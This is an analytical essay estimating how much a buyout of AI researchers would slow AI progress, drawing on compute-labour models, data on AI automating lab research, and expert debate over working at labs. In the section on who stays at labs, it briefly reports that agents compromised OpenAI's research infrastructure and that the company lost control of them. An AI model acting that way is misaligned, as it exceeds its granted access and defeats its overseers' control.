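If 1,000 AI researchers took a buyout, 900 of whom would otherwise have stayed, and the labs replaced half of those 900, the labs would be 450 researchers short. The replacement rate is a guess, and a shortage of 450 people might slow AI a good deal or hardly at all.

### How easily labs can replace people

A lab that loses staff can raise pay to attract others. How many come depends on the labour supply elasticity, which was about 2 in the Mexican government's hiring experiment. Suppose it is also 2 for ordinary lab engineers, and that each 1% rise in pay makes the labs want 1% fewer of them. If 3% of the engineers left, pay would rise by about 1%. At that pay, the labs would attract 2% more engineers and do without the other 1%, so they would replace two of every three people they lost.

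About a thousand scientists can build the most advanced models, and higher pay can't quickly produce more of them. If the elasticity for this group were 0.1, the labs would replace only about one in eleven of those who left. Both elasticities are assumptions, but the people who are easiest for a rival employer to recruit are still likely to be the easiest for labs to replace.

It is also unclear how much one person adds. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* collects expert views on taking jobs that advance AI. One expert noted that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would increase the total by 1/6,000. Another said that top researchers and engineers single-handedly contribute large amounts of total progress. Both could be right, since the first expert was describing an average researcher and the second was describing exceptional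 ones.

The labs' pay offers suggest that they think some researchers contribute far more than others. But a lab earns most when its model is ahead of everyone else's, so a scientist who gives it a two-month lead could be worth tens of millions of dollars to it. If a rival would have made the same discovery two months later, the scientist has sped up the field by only two months.

### Are labs short of people or of compute?

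Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024 the interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That would give the company 900 times as much thinking, while compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate.

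The researchers guessed that AI progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, far less than 900 times. Most thought the time needed to run experiments would hold the company back, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute.

They thought the copies could still help by choosing better experiments, catching subtle mistakes and stopping unpromising runs early. The copies could also run many more small experiments, where writing the code is often the slow part. But a small experiment doesn't always predict how a large model will behave. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-2.

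The sample was very small, with five people from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fast progress. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an essay from around the start of 2025, argues more firmly that labs have enough researchers but too little compute for experiments. It quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would be about five times faster with ten times the compute.

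The essay also guesses that labs use about 60% of their compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. If so, a lab that had lost researchers could double its compute for experiments by moving a sixth of its customer compute there, though it would lose revenue.

A good thought experiment supports the view that researchers matter more. A lab with all of OpenAI's compute would plainly fall behind if its staff thought ten times more slowly and its best researcher were only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. It might move at a tenth of OpenAI's speed. If worse researchers would make so much difference, it would be a strange coincidence for better or faster ones to make almost none.

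A defender of the compute view can reply that the slow lab would have more chips than its staff could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more. That may be true, but even the slow lab could use extra chips to search automatically through many model designs. The thought experiment is persuasive about a lab that loses most of its research ability, but career programmes would remove a few per cent of that ability at most.

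### What one equation implies

Economists call two inputs substitutes if one can do the other's job, and complements if each makes the other more useful. In a cotton factory, for example, a faster loom doesn't raise output if the packing machine is already working at its limit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes researchers and compute as complements, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and compute is wasted without good ideas to test.

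Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk. It covers progress in software, meaning better algorithms and training methods:

**Software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45**

If labour falls by 10% and compute stays the same, an exponent of 0.55 on labour means progress slows by about 5.6%, because 0.9^0.55 is about 0.944. The slowdown would be the full 10% if the exponent were 1, and zero if it were 0.

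Other estimates give labour a smaller role. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats labour and compute as about equally important, an exponent of 0.5 for each. The Gemini researcher's guess implies about 0.7 for compute, and so 0.3 for labour if the two sum to 1. Forethought's interviewees thought 900 times the labour would make progress 2 to 20 times faster, which implies a labour exponent between 0.10 and 0.44.

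| Basis of the estimate | Exponent on labour | Slowdown if labour falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's model | 0.55 | 5.6% |
| Cotra's simple model | 0.50 | 5.1% |
| The Gemini researcher's guess | 0.30 | 3.1% |
| Forethought's interviews | 0.10–0.44 | 1.1–4.5% |

The interview figures probably understate how much a lab would lose if existing staff left, because the nine-hundredth copy of a researcher would add much less than the first.

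Some versions of the model make labour and compute stronger complements, so that even unlimited labour would speed up progress only about fourfold. Critics point out that compute for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour has grown perhaps a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. They argue that if the two were such strong complements, labour would have become a hard limit long ago. One reply is that frontier models have grown too, so the number of near-frontier experiments a lab has enough compute to run may have changed little.

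Greenblatt's exponent gives a rough estimate of the buyout's effect. Suppose the 20,900 researchers and engineers tracked by Zeki are the whole workforce. Losing 450 average ones would cut labour by 2.2% and software progress by 1.2%, so a year's progress would take about four days longer. If each of the 450 contributed ten times the average, labour would fall by 21.5% and software progress by 12.5%, and the delay would be about seven weeks. AI progress as a whole would slow by less, because labs also improve their models by training them with more compute.

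These figures assume that somebody else uses the compute the missing researchers would have used. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) suggests this is realistic. When the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons in August, the compute allocated to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the lost compute went to other models.

### How much of the research AI already does

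In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is not an independent measurement.

In a follow-up report in November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so these figures don't mean that agents do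 46% of OpenAI's research.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

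METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

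Tadepalli thinks 80% is too high. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for testing ideas, and some of the speed-up would come from that compute. By this reasoning, AI itself accounts for less than half of the speed-up.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, worked out how much AI must be helping each researcher. Doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If the rate of improvement scales with research labour to the power of 0.5, labour must rise four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so she puts the present increase at about ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this no matter how many people it hired.

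The effect of career programmes looks small compared with a change of that size. If a lab's rate of progress doubled and departures then slowed it by 12.5%, the lab would still progress 75% faster than before.

### What automation does to the value of one researcher

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and AI agents increase its total research labour tenfold. If the agents work mostly by themselves, they supply nine-tenths of the labour, and losing 20 researchers reduces the total by only 0.2%. If each researcher instead directs agents that could do little without her, losing 20 researchers reduces the total by 2%, the same share as before automation. That 2% represents more progress than it did before, because the lab is moving faster.

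Researchers still seem to be needed to direct the agents. In September, OpenAI said people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. More than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was a tiny part of what they wrote. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, which would make the people who can do them harder to spare.

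*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) gives another reason to think people still matter. It estimated that, as of March, agents could advance an optimisation problem by about as much as a month of professional effort before stalling. Adding more agents helped less than adding more people would, but stronger models have come out since.

Some researchers also use far more AI than others. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports spending of up to $23,000 a day by November. High spending doesn't prove that someone's research is good, but a small number of people may now direct a large share of the agents' work. Losing one of them could hurt a lab more than it would have in 2024, unless a colleague could take over their agents.

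This advantage may not last. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which AI leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of the year.

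A trend that began in February could easily flatten. But if Todd is roughly right, a new doctoral programme would have its main effect after most human researchers had stopped mattering to the pace of AI. In one scenario from an Anthropic report, described by The Decoder, AI improves itself and only compute limits how fast it improves. People who want slower AI would then do better to limit compute, and Tadepalli argues that his analysis favours regulating the compute used for research. To affect AI before then, a career programme would have to recruit senior lab staff soon.

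### Who would be left at the labs

Adverse selection is the risk that an appeal to conscience removes the most careful people from a field and leaves the rest. *Devil’s Advocate*, a LessWrong post that replies to Soares's request to stop advancing AI, makes the argument in roughly these steps:

1. A field is dangerous, and someone urges thoughtful and conscientious people to stay out of it.
2. Those people are more likely than others to listen.
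3. If few people have the right skills, or the field hasn't reached a critical mass, their absence will slow it down or stop it.
4. If the field already has a critical mass, it will carry on without them, and its remaining members will be less careful on average.
5. AI has a critical mass.
6. AI is more likely to go well if careful people help to develop it.

The post concludes that thoughtful people should consider joining the strongest teams at companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta.

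The third and fourth steps overlook the possibility that a field with a critical mass may carry on but more slowly. Suppose a hypothetical lab has 1,000 researchers, 300 of them careful. If 100 careful researchers leave and the lab can't replace them, the careful share falls from 30% to 22%, but software progress slows by 5.6%, using Greenblatt's exponent. If the lab replaces them with people of equal ability, only 10 of whom are careful, the share falls to 21% and progress doesn't slow. Adverse selection is therefore most worrying where labs can easily replace the people who leave.

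The sixth step is also open to dispute. One commenter replied that small improvements could matter a lot if OpenAI's approach has a good chance of success, but that a few more careful employees can't save the approach if it is doomed. Another commenter thought carefulness makes people less willing to build AI but no better at making it safe, and that people who refuse to build AI can't keep a job that requires it.

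That second reply overlooks decisions about how to build AI. In the summer of 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Careful staff may have helped bring about the pause, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons for it, having just lost control of its own agents.

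Adverse selection also depends on how an employer recruits. Soares appealed directly to conscience, and a safety organisation that pays less than a lab will mostly attract people who already have doubts about capabilities work. A trading firm that offers $500,000 and hard problems will attract both careful and careless researchers. Secure university posts and well-funded startups probably do too, so the adverse selection argument is much weaker against all three.

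*I Would Have Solved Alignment*, another LessWrong post, argues that people worried about AI do further damage by staying out of the labs. Labs with fewer of them would hire fewer safety researchers, and safety researchers elsewhere would have less compute and less contact with the people building advanced models. Governments would also hear fewer warnings from respected AI researchers, which would make a legally enforced pause less likely. The post doesn't object to every way of slowing AI, and notes that government rules would also bind people who aren't worried, whereas a voluntary agreement between labs would affect only the worried labs.

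A careful reply accepted most of these drawbacks but noted that the companies would presumably make less progress too. It recommended judging each job separately and reassessing it after starting. Someone who joined OpenAI to argue for safety should ask what she is working on, whether she is still arguing for safety, and whether her colleagues are changing her views more than she is changing theirs. A researcher can also leave a lab and keep the credibility of having worked there. Coxon's warning attracted attention because he had just left Anthropic.

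### What eleven experts advised

For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce the risks of AI should take a job that advances its capabilities. By a rough count, four of the eleven who answered leaned towards taking such jobs, four leaned against, and three thought it depended heavily on the work. The answers seem to predate GPT-4's release in March 2023, since one refers to safety work that OpenAI "will have done" on it, so the respondents were not considering labs where AI does much of the research.

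The firmest opponents of capabilities work expected AI to arrive before anyone knew how to control it. One thought the harm of speeding up AI completely outweighed any influence an employee might have over colleagues. Another objected most to publishing advances and exciting investors, and suggested working for a company that keeps its research private and stays behind the frontier.

Supporters of working at a lab thought junior employees learn a great deal there and add little to its capabilities. One advised spending at least 95% of working time doing the job well and the rest questioning the company's decisions. The same supporter advised remaining able to afford to leave, which would be difficult for someone with several million dollars in unvested shares.

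Another expert cared most about trust between the leading labs. This expert thought a capabilities job is probably worthwhile for someone who can make one major lab 1% less likely to expect another to betray it, but that an employee with an idea that would bring AGI forward by six months should probably keep it from the employer.

Two of the experts who were open to lab jobs warned that people's views change there. One had noticed that staff at capabilities labs tend to think AI safety will be fairly easy, and suspected this was partly due to wishful thinking and social pressure. The other would recommend a lab job for learning skills only to people who kept up friendships with others worried about AI. This expert also thought that anyone planning to lobby from the inside should do so from a very senior job.

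Much of the disagreement is about how much one person matters. The expert who mentioned 1/6,000 used it to argue that joining a lab does little harm. But if one researcher hardly affects a lab's speed, it isn't obvious why one careful researcher should affect its safety. The expert answered that few people bring safety concerns into mainstream AI research, so another one makes more difference. That is plausible for someone who becomes influential, but less so for a junior engineer who rarely meets decision-makers.

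80,000 Hours calls this a hard question on which reasonable people disagree. Its own guidance still advises against most capabilities jobs, with exceptions.

### What slower AI would cost

Some people would consider it a loss if a career programme did slow AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Sam Altman of OpenAI has asked people to imagine housing, food and education halving in price every two years for decades. Both men run companies that would profit if investors believed them. But if they are even partly right, slowing AI would delay new treatments, and people would die whom those treatments could have saved.

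The growth essay that quotes both predictions gives a more cautious forecast, that AI will bring economic growth of 3% to 9% a year. If AI adds three percentage points to yearly growth, a seven-week delay would leave the economy about 0.4% smaller than without the delay, for as long as the faster growth lasted. That loss is small compared with a real reduction in the risk of catastrophe, but it is a substantial waste if the risk is negligible or the delay does nothing to reduce it.

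A delay may also fail to make AI safer. OpenAI argues that automated researchers could help solve safety problems and defend against dangerous AI, though it admits that safety may not keep pace. One of the experts consulted by 80,000 Hours suggested that labs that spend heavily on large models now will have less room for a sudden increase later, giving society more time with systems just short of AGI. Similarly, if researchers left for a few years while companies kept buying chips, those who returned could catch up quickly.

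In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects that AI able to improve itself could do enormous good in science and health care but might also make it easier for people to lose control. According to The Decoder, the company thinks the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that safety research can catch up. A coordinated pause could apply to every lab at once and be timed to a particular danger, whereas a career programme slows whichever labs happen to lose people.

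Someone who expects AI to do great good could still support some of the alternative jobs. An engineer who leaves a lab to build software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations will help patients whether or not AI slows down. That case is harder to make if she leaves for a trading desk.
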